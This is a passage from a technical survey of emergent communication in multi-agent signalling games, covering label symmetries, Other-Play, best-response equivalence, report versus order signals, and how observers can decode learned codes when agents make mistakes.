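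With one step and no public information, there is only one context and the two notions coincide. According to Chauhan and Bera, this is why the distinction has not come up in research on one-step signalling games. It does not matter in the grid game either, where the speaker sends one message per episode. In a longer game, an observer who assumed fixed labels could badly misread the messages. In the team that reverses its labels, $x$ would on average follow red as often as green, and the messages would look like noise until the observer separated odd steps from even ones.

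### The conditions in the two running examples

The grid game is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Perfect play on a five-by-five board takes only 13 messages, so a speaker with 25 or more has more than it needs, and all 2,810,694 lossless partitions are equally good.

Supplying fewer messages would not be enough to fix this. With exactly 13 messages, the speaker has to divide the board into twelve pairs of neighbours and one single cell, and there are more than 1,500 ways to do that. With 12 messages, the limit becomes binding, but the board is symmetrical, so a quarter turn changes any optimal partition into one of equal value. This gives a different code unless the turn leaves the partition unchanged. A designer who wanted a unique code would also have to make some goals or starting cells more common than others.

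Trained agents may not use all this freedom. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) reports that agents in signalling games tended towards codes that carried only the information the listener needed, even when their messages had room for much more. Agents with the same tendency in the grid game would use one message for many neighbouring goals. Knowing of this tendency would give an observer a reason to expect shared messages, which optimality alone does not.

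The game with five situations fails all three conditions. The speaker has three messages but needs only two for perfect play, the listener's act never depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$, and codes X and Y have the same value.

Here, changing the task solves the problem. Suppose the listener must also bring breathing masks for a fire or a gas leak, but not for a flood or a bomb threat. Perfect play now requires three messages, and only code X's partition achieves it. An observer who sees the listener pick up the masks after $a$ knows that there is a fire or a gas leak. Keeping the original task but removing one of the three messages would also leave a single orbit. The speaker would then have one message for all four emergencies. The observer would understand this message completely but learn less from it.

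### Other-Play

Researchers studying zero-shot coordination reached a similar idea several years earlier. They try to train agents that can work with partners they have never met, and they usually measure success by cross-play, which means pairing agents from separate training runs.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together learn to agree on one of the nine, but a stranger can't tell from the game which one. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random earn about 0.11 points on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both single out.

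Other-Play trains agents to make this kind of choice. It starts from the symmetries of a game, which are the ways to relabel its states, observations and actions without changing its rules or rewards. During training, it pairs each agent with a randomly relabelled version of its partner. For two agents with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, it maximizes

$$V_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[V(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

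where $\phi$ is a symmetry chosen at random. An agent that relies on an arbitrary label does badly under this rule, because its partner will often use a different one.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a signalling game that shows what this means for codes. The speaker sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off without losing points. It can also show the animal to the listener, which loses the team 3 points. The team gains 10 points if the listener guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Either agent can also end the game for 1 point. There are two perfect codes, "on" for cat and "on" for dog, and each earns 10. They form a single orbit, but a speaker using one code and a listener using the other score −10. With a randomly relabelled partner, each code earns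 0 on average, so Other-Play teaches the speaker to show the animal, which earns 7.

A single orbit therefore helps an observer much more than it helps a new partner. The observer can watch the team for a few rounds and see which guess follows "on". A new partner has to act before seeing any rounds, so two codes that differ only in their labels are as incompatible for it as any others.

### The same gap in the argument

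Hu and colleagues argued informally that Other-Play is the best rule that designers who cannot coordinate in advance could agree on. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that this argument relies on only one policy maximizing the Other-Play objective. When several do, separate training runs can settle on different ones. These ties are the zero-shot counterpart of those that Chauhan and Bera have to exclude. Treutlein and colleagues proved that a shared tie-breaking rule would solve the formal problem, but pointed out that such a rule is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid.

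*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) makes the condition precise. If the symmetries relate only policies of equal quality, the Other-Play value matches the average cross-play score only when all the policies that maximize that value form one equivalence class. In the paper's example of a failure, two agents choose between two levers twice, and each sees the other's first choice. After a match, both can repeat their choice or both can switch. Each habit works perfectly among agents that share it, but an agent that repeats will fail with one that switches. No relabelling of the levers turns one habit into the other. With three levers the problem disappears, because two agents that both switched would not know which of the other two levers to choose.

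Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Muglich and colleagues instead learned relabellings from play and kept those that turned good policies into other good policies, including relabellings that changed the rules of the game. Forkel and colleagues used no list. They gave agents a large bonus for acting unpredictably during training, then had them always take the action they rated highest. They proved that with a large enough bonus, idealized training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game.

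Most of these methods were tested on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, which gives $5! = 120$ symmetries, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains.

| Study | Training method | Score with own partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
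| Hu and colleagues | Ordinary training | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| | Other-Play, plus practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Muglich and colleagues | Other-Play with the 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| | Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Forkel and colleagues | Small bonus for unpredictability | 24.51 | 15.45 |
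| | Larger bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

All seven groups of agents play almost equally well with their own partners, so a high score is weak evidence that a stranger could understand them. The studies used different learning algorithms, so it is safest to compare results within a single study. Muglich and colleagues' results suggest that colour symmetries account for only part of the incompatibility between separately trained agents, and the rest seems to come from differences that go beyond labels.

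Forkel and colleagues' method also has a limit. If the penalty for showing the animal were 8 points instead of 3, showing it would still be the best choice for strangers, with a score of 2. But a bonus large enough to remove arbitrary codes also makes the listener unreliable during training, so the speaker learns to end the game for 1 point.

### Work from 2026

Separate runs of one program are not fully independent, since they differ only in their random numbers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, therefore built 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai and kept the 11 that played well with their own partners. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

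*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents can coordinate after Other-Play has removed arbitrary conventions. In the simplest game, two agents must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play keeps them from learning "always pick green" but gives them nothing else to agree on. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see which card its partner is attending to, so they can settle on a card during the episode. This raised cross-play scores above those of Other-Play alone in all three games tested.

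Language models are a different case, because their labels are ordinary words. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, 2026) gave several models a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal guarantees 5 points. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each called its choice the usual or natural one. More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues added a written instruction to avoid any signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one, the models consistently showed the animal.

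Familiar labels can also help single out one code from an orbit. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, models had to write programs that would play together, and nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, although the reverse would have worked as well. An observer of such agents could make the same guess, but alphabetical order is an unreliable clue because translation can reverse it, as when "cat" and "dog" become *Katze* and *Hund* in German.

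## When two codes count as the same

Cope and McBurney put two codes in the same communication-level class if they differ only in their labels. This suits an observer, who can learn the labels by watching, but not a new partner, who needs to know them from the first move. Research on how agents join a team has produced a different equivalence, which takes labels into account and treats two codes as the same if a partner should act the same way with both.

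### Partners that call for the same response

In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues ask what a driver has to know about other drivers. She needs to know which side of the road they use and that they stop at red lights, but not where they are going or whether their cars are automatic.

To make this distinction exact, write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and $\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})$ for the set of policies with which agent $i$ earns the most against them. Two partner policies are strategically equivalent for agent $i$ when these sets are identical:

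$$\pi_{-i} \sim_i \pi'_{-i} \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi'_{-i}).$$

Suppose an agent has narrowed its partner's policy down to some set. Lauffer and colleagues call the set strategically unambiguous if every policy in it has the same best responses. They prove that the largest such sets are exactly the equivalence classes. All policies in an unambiguous set have the same best responses, so the set lies inside one class. Any policy outside that class has different best responses, so adding it to the class would make the set ambiguous. An agent that knows its partner's class therefore knows all its own best responses, and with any less information it might not.

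Their example is a game in which player X chooses A or B, player Y chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X doesn't need to distinguish C from E, because A is the best response to both. If Y plays D with probability $d$, X earns $1 - d$ on average by playing A and $d$ by playing B. Y's infinitely many policies therefore fall into three classes: A is best when $d$ is below ½, B is best when $d$ is above ½, and both are equally good when $d$ is ½.

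Partner policies in the same class can still lead to different rewards. X's best response is A both to a partner that always plays C and to one that plays D 40 per cent of the time, but X earns 1 with the first and 0.6 with the second. Lauffer and colleagues therefore define a finer "valued" relation, which also requires the best responses to earn the same reward.

The theorem describes what an agent must know to list *all* its best responses. The agent may need to know less to find just one. For example, if X knows only that $d$ is at most ½, two classes are still possible, but A is a best response in both.

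### What cooks have to know about each other

In a game with many steps, it would take far too long to compare whole policies one by one. Lauffer and colleagues instead work backwards from the last step, using the valued relation. At any point in the game, two partner policies are equivalent if they meet two conditions:

1. The same next actions are best against both, and these actions lead to the same expected reward.
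2. The policies are still equivalent after each of those actions, whatever the agent then observes.

At the last step, the algorithm compares only single actions. One step earlier, it combines each action the partner could take now with each class of ways to continue. It needs only one example from each class, so if a thousand continuations fall into three classes, it checks three. In one test, an older method for finding best responses reached the 30-minute limit whenever the game had more than two steps.

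Lauffer and colleagues applied this to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward by putting vegetables into pots:

| Kitchen | Task | Classes | What a cook has to know about its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in | Add a tomato, then an onion exactly one step later, within 7 steps | 2 | Who fetches which vegetable |
| Locked-in, with the pot blocking the view | The same | 6 | Who fetches which vegetable, and whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6 |
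| Schelling | Put two onions into pots within 8 steps | 2 | Who uses the central tile first |
| Cramped | Put two onions into pots within 9 steps | 2 | Who collects the onions first |
| Coordination Ring | Put an onion and a tomato into the same pot within 11 steps | 1 | Nothing |

In the Coordination Ring, the cooks can use different pots, fetch different vegetables and walk round the central island in different ways. They don't have to agree on any of this in advance, because each cook can watch the other and adapt. For the last three kitchens, the analysis covers only partners that would play well from any point in the game, so it excludes cooks that block the way on purpose. In the Locked-in kitchen, blocking the view triples the number of classes, because the cooks can no longer see when to act.

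A trained agent can struggle with a new partner even when the two don't need to agree on anything beforehand. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten pairs of cooks separately in a longer version of the Coordination Ring. The cooks earned 214 points on average with their own partners and only 96 with partners from other runs. The researchers then repeated the training but started episodes from situations that had come up when different agents were paired. The agents still trained only with their own partners, so they couldn't develop conventions with partners from other runs, yet their score with those partners rose to 198. Many of the original failures had therefore come from unfamiliar situations.

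Gessler and colleagues isolate this problem in their Button Game. The speaker sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even depends only on the animal, so the listener can always guess correctly, whichever button the speaker presses. Agents trained in pairs still failed with new partners, because each listener had learned only about the bulbs its own speaker lit. A listener trained with a speaker that pressed buttons at random succeeded with every speaker.

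Speakers that prefer different buttons are not equivalent under the strict definition, because a listener can respond perfectly to a speaker that always presses the first button and still be wrong about every other bulb. But reading the number as odd or even is a best response to all of these speakers. An agent may not need to know its partner's class if one response suits several classes, as in the game with A and B.

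An agent can also learn about its partner during play. Gessler and colleagues designed some OvercookedV2 kitchens so that no fixed policy would work with strangers and the cooks would have to establish a convention during the episode. Existing training methods did badly there. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) instead had language models write the cooks' policies as programs, test them with copies of themselves and revise them. On the wide version of these kitchens, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 points with their own partners and 218 with programs from separate runs. Agents trained with Other-Play had scored 175 and −11 respectively. Hayler and colleagues had found language models unreliable even in simple coordination games, but Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them revise their programs. Memory of the benchmark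 is unlikely to explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs also beat every earlier method.

### The two relations on the same cases

Cope and McBurney's relation compares whole teams, while best-response equivalence compares partners from one agent's point of view. We can apply both to speakers by asking whether their teams belong to the same communication-level class and whether a listener should respond to them the same way.

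In Lewis's game the speaker has four possible rules. Two of them distinguish the states, and these have opposite best responses. The other two always send the same signal, so every listener earns ½ and all responses are equally good. The rules therefore fall into three best-response classes, and *Who Needs to Know?* reports the same three for an equivalent game. The two signalling systems are in different best-response classes, although they form a single communication-level class.

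Conversely, no relabelling turns code X into code Y, but the listener should respond to both in the same way.

| Speakers | Same communication-level class? | Same best responses for the listener? |
|---|---|---|
| The two signalling systems in Lewis's game | Yes | No |
| Codes X and Y | No | Yes |
| Code X, and code X with $a$ and $b$ exchanged | Yes | Yes |
| On the two-by-two board, one that names the goal's row and one that names its column | No | No |

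One relation is finer than another if any two things that are equivalent under the first are also equivalent under the second. The first two rows of the table show that neither relation is finer than the other.

The disagreement over X and Y arises because two messages call for the same response. Suppose instead that each situation has one correct act and no two messages call for the same act. If two speakers both allow perfect play and have the same best response, they must then use identical codes, because the correct act in each situation determines the message. In such games, including Lewis's, best-response equivalence is the finer relation.

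### Joining the team or reading its messages

Best-response equivalence suits someone who wants to join the team. In the game with five situations, 48 codes allow perfect play. The speaker can use any of the three messages for situation 5 and either of the remaining two for each of the other four situations, which gives $3 \times 2^4 = 48$. A new listener only has to find out which message stands for situation 5. If it then chooses act 2 after that message and act 1 after the others, it will play perfectly whichever of the 16 remaining codes the speaker uses.

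A new speaker has the same freedom. If the listener chooses act 2 only after $c$, the new speaker must use $c$ for situation 5 but can use $a$ and $b$ freely. It could switch from code X to code Y without hurting the team's performance.

To learn what the speaker knows, an outsider such as the fire brigade needs the details that a new teammate can ignore. The outsider can learn from the communication-level class how the speaker groups the emergencies, but also needs the labels.

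Changing the task can also affect one relation but not the other. Best responses depend on the rewards, so once the listener has to bring breathing masks for a fire or a gas leak, codes X and Y no longer lead to the same responses. But each code still groups the emergencies as it did before, so an outsider who has learned those groups can still use them.

### Reports and orders

A message that leads someone to leave a building could mean "there is a fire" or "get out". Lewis considered this ambiguity in *Convention*. He distinguished signals *that* something is the case from signals *to* do something, according to who has to deliberate (Huttegger, 2007, *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*). If the speaker passes on what it sees and the listener works out what to do, the signal is a report, or indicative. If the speaker works out what should happen and the listener just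 acts, it is an order, or imperative. If both descriptions fit, it is neutral.

Huttegger applies the test to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When the monkeys hear the snake call, they stand on two legs and look around, so they still have to decide what to do. When they hear the leopard call, they run up a tree at once. Huttegger suggests that the snake call is more like a report and the leopard call more like an order.

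California ground squirrels usually give one call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground. They sometimes use the "ground" call for a distant bird and the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close. Huttegger proposes that the calls distinguish slow approaches from urgent danger. An observer who had seen only typical cases would have matched each call with a kind of animal instead.

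In Lewis's basic game, every signal in a signalling system matches both a state and an act. Huttegger concludes that the game has too little structure to separate reports from orders. Michael Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) likewise describes these meanings as what seem to be "hybrids between assertions and directives".

Huttegger's solution was to add deliberation to the game. The speaker should deliberate in one state and the listener in the other, and the players earn a reward only if the right player deliberates and the listener chooses the correct act. Chen (2025) reviews two objections in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*. Franke pointed out that field linguists don't identify imperatives by checking who deliberated. Kevin Zollman objected that the signals in Huttegger's model still reveal both the state and the act, whereas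 he thinks a report should reveal only the state and an order only the act.

In Zollman's own model, one speaker sends messages to two listeners who must perform different acts, and the state determines which listener performs which act. The speaker can tell both listeners the state with the same message, and each then works out which act to perform. Or the speaker can send each listener a message specifying its act, in which case neither message alone reveals the state.

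An observer can apply this test to Cope and McBurney's two speakers, in the version of the grid game where the speaker also sees the listener's cell. "Go up!" determines the next move but leaves many possible goals. With "Go to tile 9!", the goal is fixed and the next move depends on where the listener is. So if the same message is followed by different first moves, the speaker is not using the direction code. This result depends on what counts as an act. If an act is the whole trip to a destination, the tile message determines both the goal and the act, and is as neutral as a signal in Lewis's game.

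### Messages with parts

Natural languages often mark the difference between reports and orders, as in "The door is closed" and "Close the door". Chen built a game in which such a marker can arise. The speaker sees two features of the situation, $A$ and $B$, and the listener sees a third, $C$. Each feature has two values, and the correct acts are:

| The speaker sees | Correct act if the listener sees $c_1$ | Correct act if the listener sees $c_2$ |
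|---|---|---|
| $a_1, b_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a_1, b_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $a_2, b_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $a_2, b_2$ | 2 | 1 |

The listener can act on $B$ alone when $A$ is $a_1$, but has to combine $B$ with what it sees when $A$ is $a_2$. A message has two parts, each with two possible values, so there are four messages for the speaker's four observations and 24 codes that allow perfect play. In eight of these codes, one part of the message always gives $A$ and the other always gives $B$. Chen interprets the part that gives $A$ as a marker of whether the listener should act at once or think first. In the other 16 codes, at least one part has no fixed meaning. The same value of that part might stand for $b_1$ in one message and $b_2$ in another. In Chen's simulations, agents that learned to play perfectly arrived at one of the eight codes with fixed meanings about a third of the time, which matches their share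 of the 24.

Neither equivalence relation distinguishes the orderly codes from the others. All 24 codes give each observation its own message, so they have the same partition and form one communication-level class. Each requires a different response from the listener, so they form 24 best-response classes. Both relations treat a message as a single label, but an observer who noticed the parts could decode an orderly code faster, because a part keeps its meaning from one message to the next.

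### What an optimal message has to carry

Chauhan and Bera approach the same question from the speaker's side, asking what a speaker should send over a limited channel. They conclude that an optimal message depends only on the parts of the speaker's observations that matter to the listener's choice.

In the theorem, $H$ is the history of what the speaker has seen, $M$ is its message and $U$ is any source of random numbers that the agents share. A further quantity, $\Psi$, summarizes what $H$ implies about two things: what the listener is likely to have seen, and how much the team would gain from each possible response. The result is

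$$I(H; M \mid \Psi, U) = 0,$$

which means that to anyone who already knows $\Psi$ and $U$, the message gives no further information about the speaker's history.

Chauhan and Bera prove this by contradiction. Suppose an optimal message carried information beyond the value of $\Psi$. The speaker could replace it with a message drawn at random from those it sends for the same value of $\Psi$. The team would earn the same reward and use less of the channel, so if channel use is penalized, the original message can't have been optimal.

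The condition is that the team would gain from a little more capacity at that step. Formally, the multiplier on the capacity limit, which measures this gain, must be greater than zero. If the channel has room to spare, an optimal message can include unnecessary detail.

In the game with five situations, the listener needs to know only whether situation 5 has occurred, which takes 0.72 bits on average. Codes X and Y carry 1.52 bits, and naming the exact situation would take 2.32 bits. If the channel allowed less than 0.72 bits, the theorem would rule out both X and Y, and an optimal message could carry no information about which of the four emergencies had occurred. If the channel instead allows three free messages, the theorem doesn't apply and both codes are optimal.

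A speaker with few bits can waste them by trying to describe everything it observes. In a family of small test problems, Chauhan and Bera compared an optimal code with the code that best reconstructed the speaker's observation from the same number of bits. The optimal code scored 1.0 and the reconstruction code about 0.906. Communication was worth 0.20 in total, so the reconstruction code lost 47 per cent of that value. The percentage varies with the test problems, but the reconstruction code still does worse.

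The theorem also assumes that the listener can use the information in whatever form it arrives. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*. They prove that a shorter message can keep everything relevant to the listener's next action and still leave a limited listener almost at chance on a choice it would get right every time from the uncompressed information. In their experiments with language models, short messages from one model to another raised accuracy on a coding benchmark from 0.633 to 0.775 but lowered it on a tool-use benchmark from 0.889 to 0.653. Because missing content could also cause such a drop, they replayed the same messages to different listeners, and found cases where a listener recovered the right content but still took the wrong action. For listeners like these, two codes with the same partition may not be equally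 good, because the wording of a message affects whether the listener can act on it.

### What a learned code carried

Chauhan and Bera also measured what a code meant after two agents had learned it. A drone saw which of four sectors contained a goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. The drone could send one of four messages at each step. The messages had no meaning at first, but after learning, the agents reached the goal in 98 per cent of episodes.

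To test a possible meaning, Chauhan and Bera made the best possible dictionary from messages to values of that meaning, and counted how often it was right. They then subtracted the success rate of always guessing the most common value. The difference is called lift. If the dictionary were right 60 per cent of the time and the constant guess 45 per cent, the lift would be 0.15. They averaged the results over 25 training runs with 48 episodes each:

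| Possible meaning | Lift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sector that contains the goal | 0.176 | 0.141 to 0.213 |
| Direction in which the vehicle needs to steer | 0.167 | 0.137 to 0.197 |
| Whether to turn left or right | 0.058 | 0.040 to 0.077 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.021 | 0.011 to 0.033 |
| Time elapsed | 0.011 | 0.006 to 0.017 |
| Whether the vehicle already points the right way | 0.003 | 0.000 to 0.010 |

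The code conveyed the sector, which is a report, and the steering direction, which is closer to an order, about equally well. Chauhan and Bera conclude that it mixed reports and orders. However, they measured each meaning separately, and the direction to steer depends partly on where the goal is. A code that conveyed only the sector would also show some lift for steering, so the two figures can't be added together.

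Both lifts are modest for a team that nearly always succeeds. The dictionary gives each message a fixed meaning, whereas the vehicle also has its own observations and receives a new message at each of up to 160 steps. If a message's meaning depends on where the vehicle is or what came before, a fixed dictionary will miss part of it.

Chauhan and Bera used their theorem to predict that the code would track the vehicle's steering and not the fixed sector label. The code tracked both, so this prediction failed, although they describe the mixture as consistent with the theorem. The theorem may not apply to this task, because it restricts a message only where more capacity would help, and here more capacity made almost no difference. A hand-written code that named the sector with the same four messages succeeded in 99.9 per cent of episodes, and an unlimited channel succeeded in 100 per cent.

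## Whether the observed agents are really optimal

Elimination rules out every goal for which the listener's moves would have been wasteful, so it works only if the listener never wastes a move. Suppose the goal is to the listener's right and the listener steps left by mistake. It has to take that step back later, so the record of the trip contains both a left and a right. No optimal listener would make both moves on one trip, and the observer concludes that no goal fits. (A wasted move into the edge of the board can go unnoticed, because the same record may also describe an efficient trip from another cell.)

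Even rare mistakes can make the observer rule out the true goal. An observer needs roughly 20 episodes with the same message to identify a goal on a five-by-five board. If each episode has four moves and the listener wastes 1 per cent of its moves, the chance that all 80 moves are good is $0.99^{80}$, or about 45 per cent, so the observer is more likely than not to rule out the true goal. More data makes this worse, because the chance that every move is good falls to about 2 per cent with 100 episodes.

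An observer with complete records can discard every trip that contains opposite moves, which in this case removes only about 4 per cent of them. But that doesn't help if the record ends before the listener has undone its mistake, because the wrong step then looks like any other and may lead the observer to rule out the true goal.

### Making mistakes unlikely instead of impossible

The usual remedy is to assume that the listener is noisily rational, which means that it prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The chance of an action rises exponentially with its value:

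$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward the team would earn if the goal were $g$ and the listener took action $a$ in cell $s$ and made no mistakes afterwards. $\beta$ measures how reliably the listener chooses the best action. The listener moves at random when $\beta = 0$ and approaches perfect play as $\beta$ grows.

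On a strip of five cells with the same rewards as in the grid game, a step away from the goal loses 2 points, one for the step and one for undoing it, and a step into the edge loses 1 point. If $\beta$ is 2.3, each lost point makes a move about ten times less likely. A listener in the middle of the strip then steps the wrong way about 1 per cent of the time, and a listener at the end walks into the edge about 9 per cent of the time.

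Suppose the observer sees only the first move of each trip, and every start is equally likely. If the goal is cell 1, the listener goes right first in 3 per cent of trips, always by mistake. For cells 2 to 5 the figures are 25, 50, 75 and 97 per cent. The true goal is cell 1, and the observer begins by considering all five goals equally likely:

| First moves | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 or 5 | Left by elimination |
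|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 left | 77% | 20% | 3% | under 1% | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| then 1 right | 26% | 58% | 15% | 1% | 2, 3, 4 |
| then 5 more left | 61% | 37% | 1% | under 1% | 2, 3, 4 |
| then 10 more left | 96% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% | 2, 3, 4 |

The one mistake cuts the probability of the true goal from 77 to 26 per cent, but later trips restore it. Elimination permanently rules out cell 1 after the first move to the right. The penalty in Cope and McBurney's learned decoder has a similar effect.

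This method needs more background knowledge than elimination because the observer has to know how often the listener starts in each cell and has to know or estimate $\beta$. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows why $\beta$ is hard to estimate. If we double every reward and halve $\beta$, the formula gives the same probabilities, so a careful agent playing for low stakes looks the same as a careless one playing for high stakes. The paper proves that, in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, knowing the scale of the rewards removes this ambiguity under certain conditions. An observer of the grid game knows that each step subtracts 1 point, so it could estimate $\beta$ from how often trips contain opposite moves.

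The formula also assumes that mistakes are random slips. Suppose a listener on the strip always begins with a step to the right, whatever the message. After 20 trips, the observer would be more than 99 per cent sure that the message meant cell 5, and would reach the same conclusion about every other message.

Trained agents can learn suboptimal strategies. When Chauhan and Bera trained their ground vehicle without any messages from the drone, it learned to stand still for all 160 steps, losing a little reward at each one. A simple hand-written program that guessed a sector and drove there succeeded in 24 per cent of episodes.

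### Telling goals from mistakes

Allowing for mistakes raises a more basic problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine what an agent wants if we don't know how rational the agent is.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$, namely one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. For example, someone who eats cake every evening may like cake and be good at getting what they want, or may hate cake and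 be very bad at avoiding it.

We might hope to reject the second story as needlessly complicated. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is hardly more complicated than the first. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as one that does for each reward what $p$ would do for its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

An agent that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it behaves exactly like an optimal agent, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the two could behave identically there as well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs from outside the observations about what counts as sensible behaviour or a likely goal.

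The same reversal appears in Lewis's game, where a perfect pair and a pair that always fails can produce the same record of signals and acts. Unlike the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer of a team knows the reward, so it has to work out only the planner and the code. In Lewis's game with two states, it can then rule out the reversed reading by assuming only that the pair does better than chance. That assumption is much weaker than optimality, but trained agents don't always meet it, as with the vehicle that learned to stand still.

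The grid game also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the listener being rational, because an episode ends only when the listener reaches the goal. Suppose the complete record of an episode on the four-by-four board is right three times, up three times, left, down. Moves into the edge have no effect, so the first six moves take the listener to (4,4) from any starting square. The last two take it to (3,3), which must be the goal whatever the listener was trying to do. In this respect a lost listener is easier to decode than a competent one, since an efficient trip such as "right, right, up" leaves six possible goals.

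An observer who cannot see whether the team succeeds still has to assume something about how well the team plays. Knowing the reward also does not help the observer tell codes X and Y apart.

### Teams stuck in a poor convention

A team can also fall short of the optimum when each agent does the best it can given what the other does, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that every optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium but that some Nash equilibria are not optimal. In his example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. They get nothing if both choose 0, a large prize if both choose 1, and a penalty if they differ. If both choose 0, neither can switch alone without incurring the penalty, however large the prize is.

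Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, list two ways for agents to be suboptimal: being away from equilibrium or acting more randomly. Neither describes the two agents that always choose 0. Under a noisy-rational model that evaluates each agent only against its partner's habits, both would count as perfectly rational.

An observer may still be able to decode such a team. Consider Lewis's game with three equally likely states and three signals. The speaker sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and picks signal 2 or 3 at random in state 3. The listener chooses act 1 after signal 1 and act 3 after signal 2 or 3. They succeed two thirds of the time, and neither can improve alone, because the speaker has no signal that would produce act 2 and the listener can only guess between states 1 and 2 after signal 1.

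An observer who assumes optimal play will read signal 1 as "state 1", since act 1 is correct only there. But signal 1 appears in two thirds of the rounds and state 1 occurs in only one third, so this reading can't be right. If the observer instead assumes only that the team is in equilibrium, the speaker must send signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 or 3 in state 3, because those signals lead to the correct acts. The remaining uses of signal 1 must then come from state 2. The observer can therefore recover the whole code from a weaker assumption than optimal play.

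A game can have many equilibria, and Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that observing only one reveals little about the rewards. If two hunters always hunt stag together, an observer learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone, but not what they would earn if both hunted hare, because that never happens. Noisy agents reveal more because they occasionally try every action, but Freihaut and Ramponi find that even noisy behaviour narrows down the rewards without identifying them. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) likewise returns a set of possible rewards when the behaviour is consistent with more than one, much as elimination returns a set of possible goals.

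Noise does not, in general, leave a team with only one equilibrium, although Freihaut and Ramponi also argue that it does this for games, as do Villin and Dimitrakakis. Suppose two noisy agents each choose one of two labels and earn 1 point if they match. With $\beta = 3$ there are three equilibria: both choose the first label 93 per cent of the time, both choose the second 93 per cent of the time, or both toss a coin. The first two disappear only when $\beta$ is 2 or less, leaving the coin toss, in which the labels carry no information. An observer therefore can't rely on a moderate amount of noise to work out which labels the team has settled on.

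### A code that training failed to find

Chauhan and Bera measured how far trained teams fall short of the optimum on a task with two robot arms. The arms hold a bar between them and must carry it to one of four targets. Only one arm sees the target. The researchers hid the bar and the partner's hand from the other arm, because it could otherwise have followed the bar's movement without a message.

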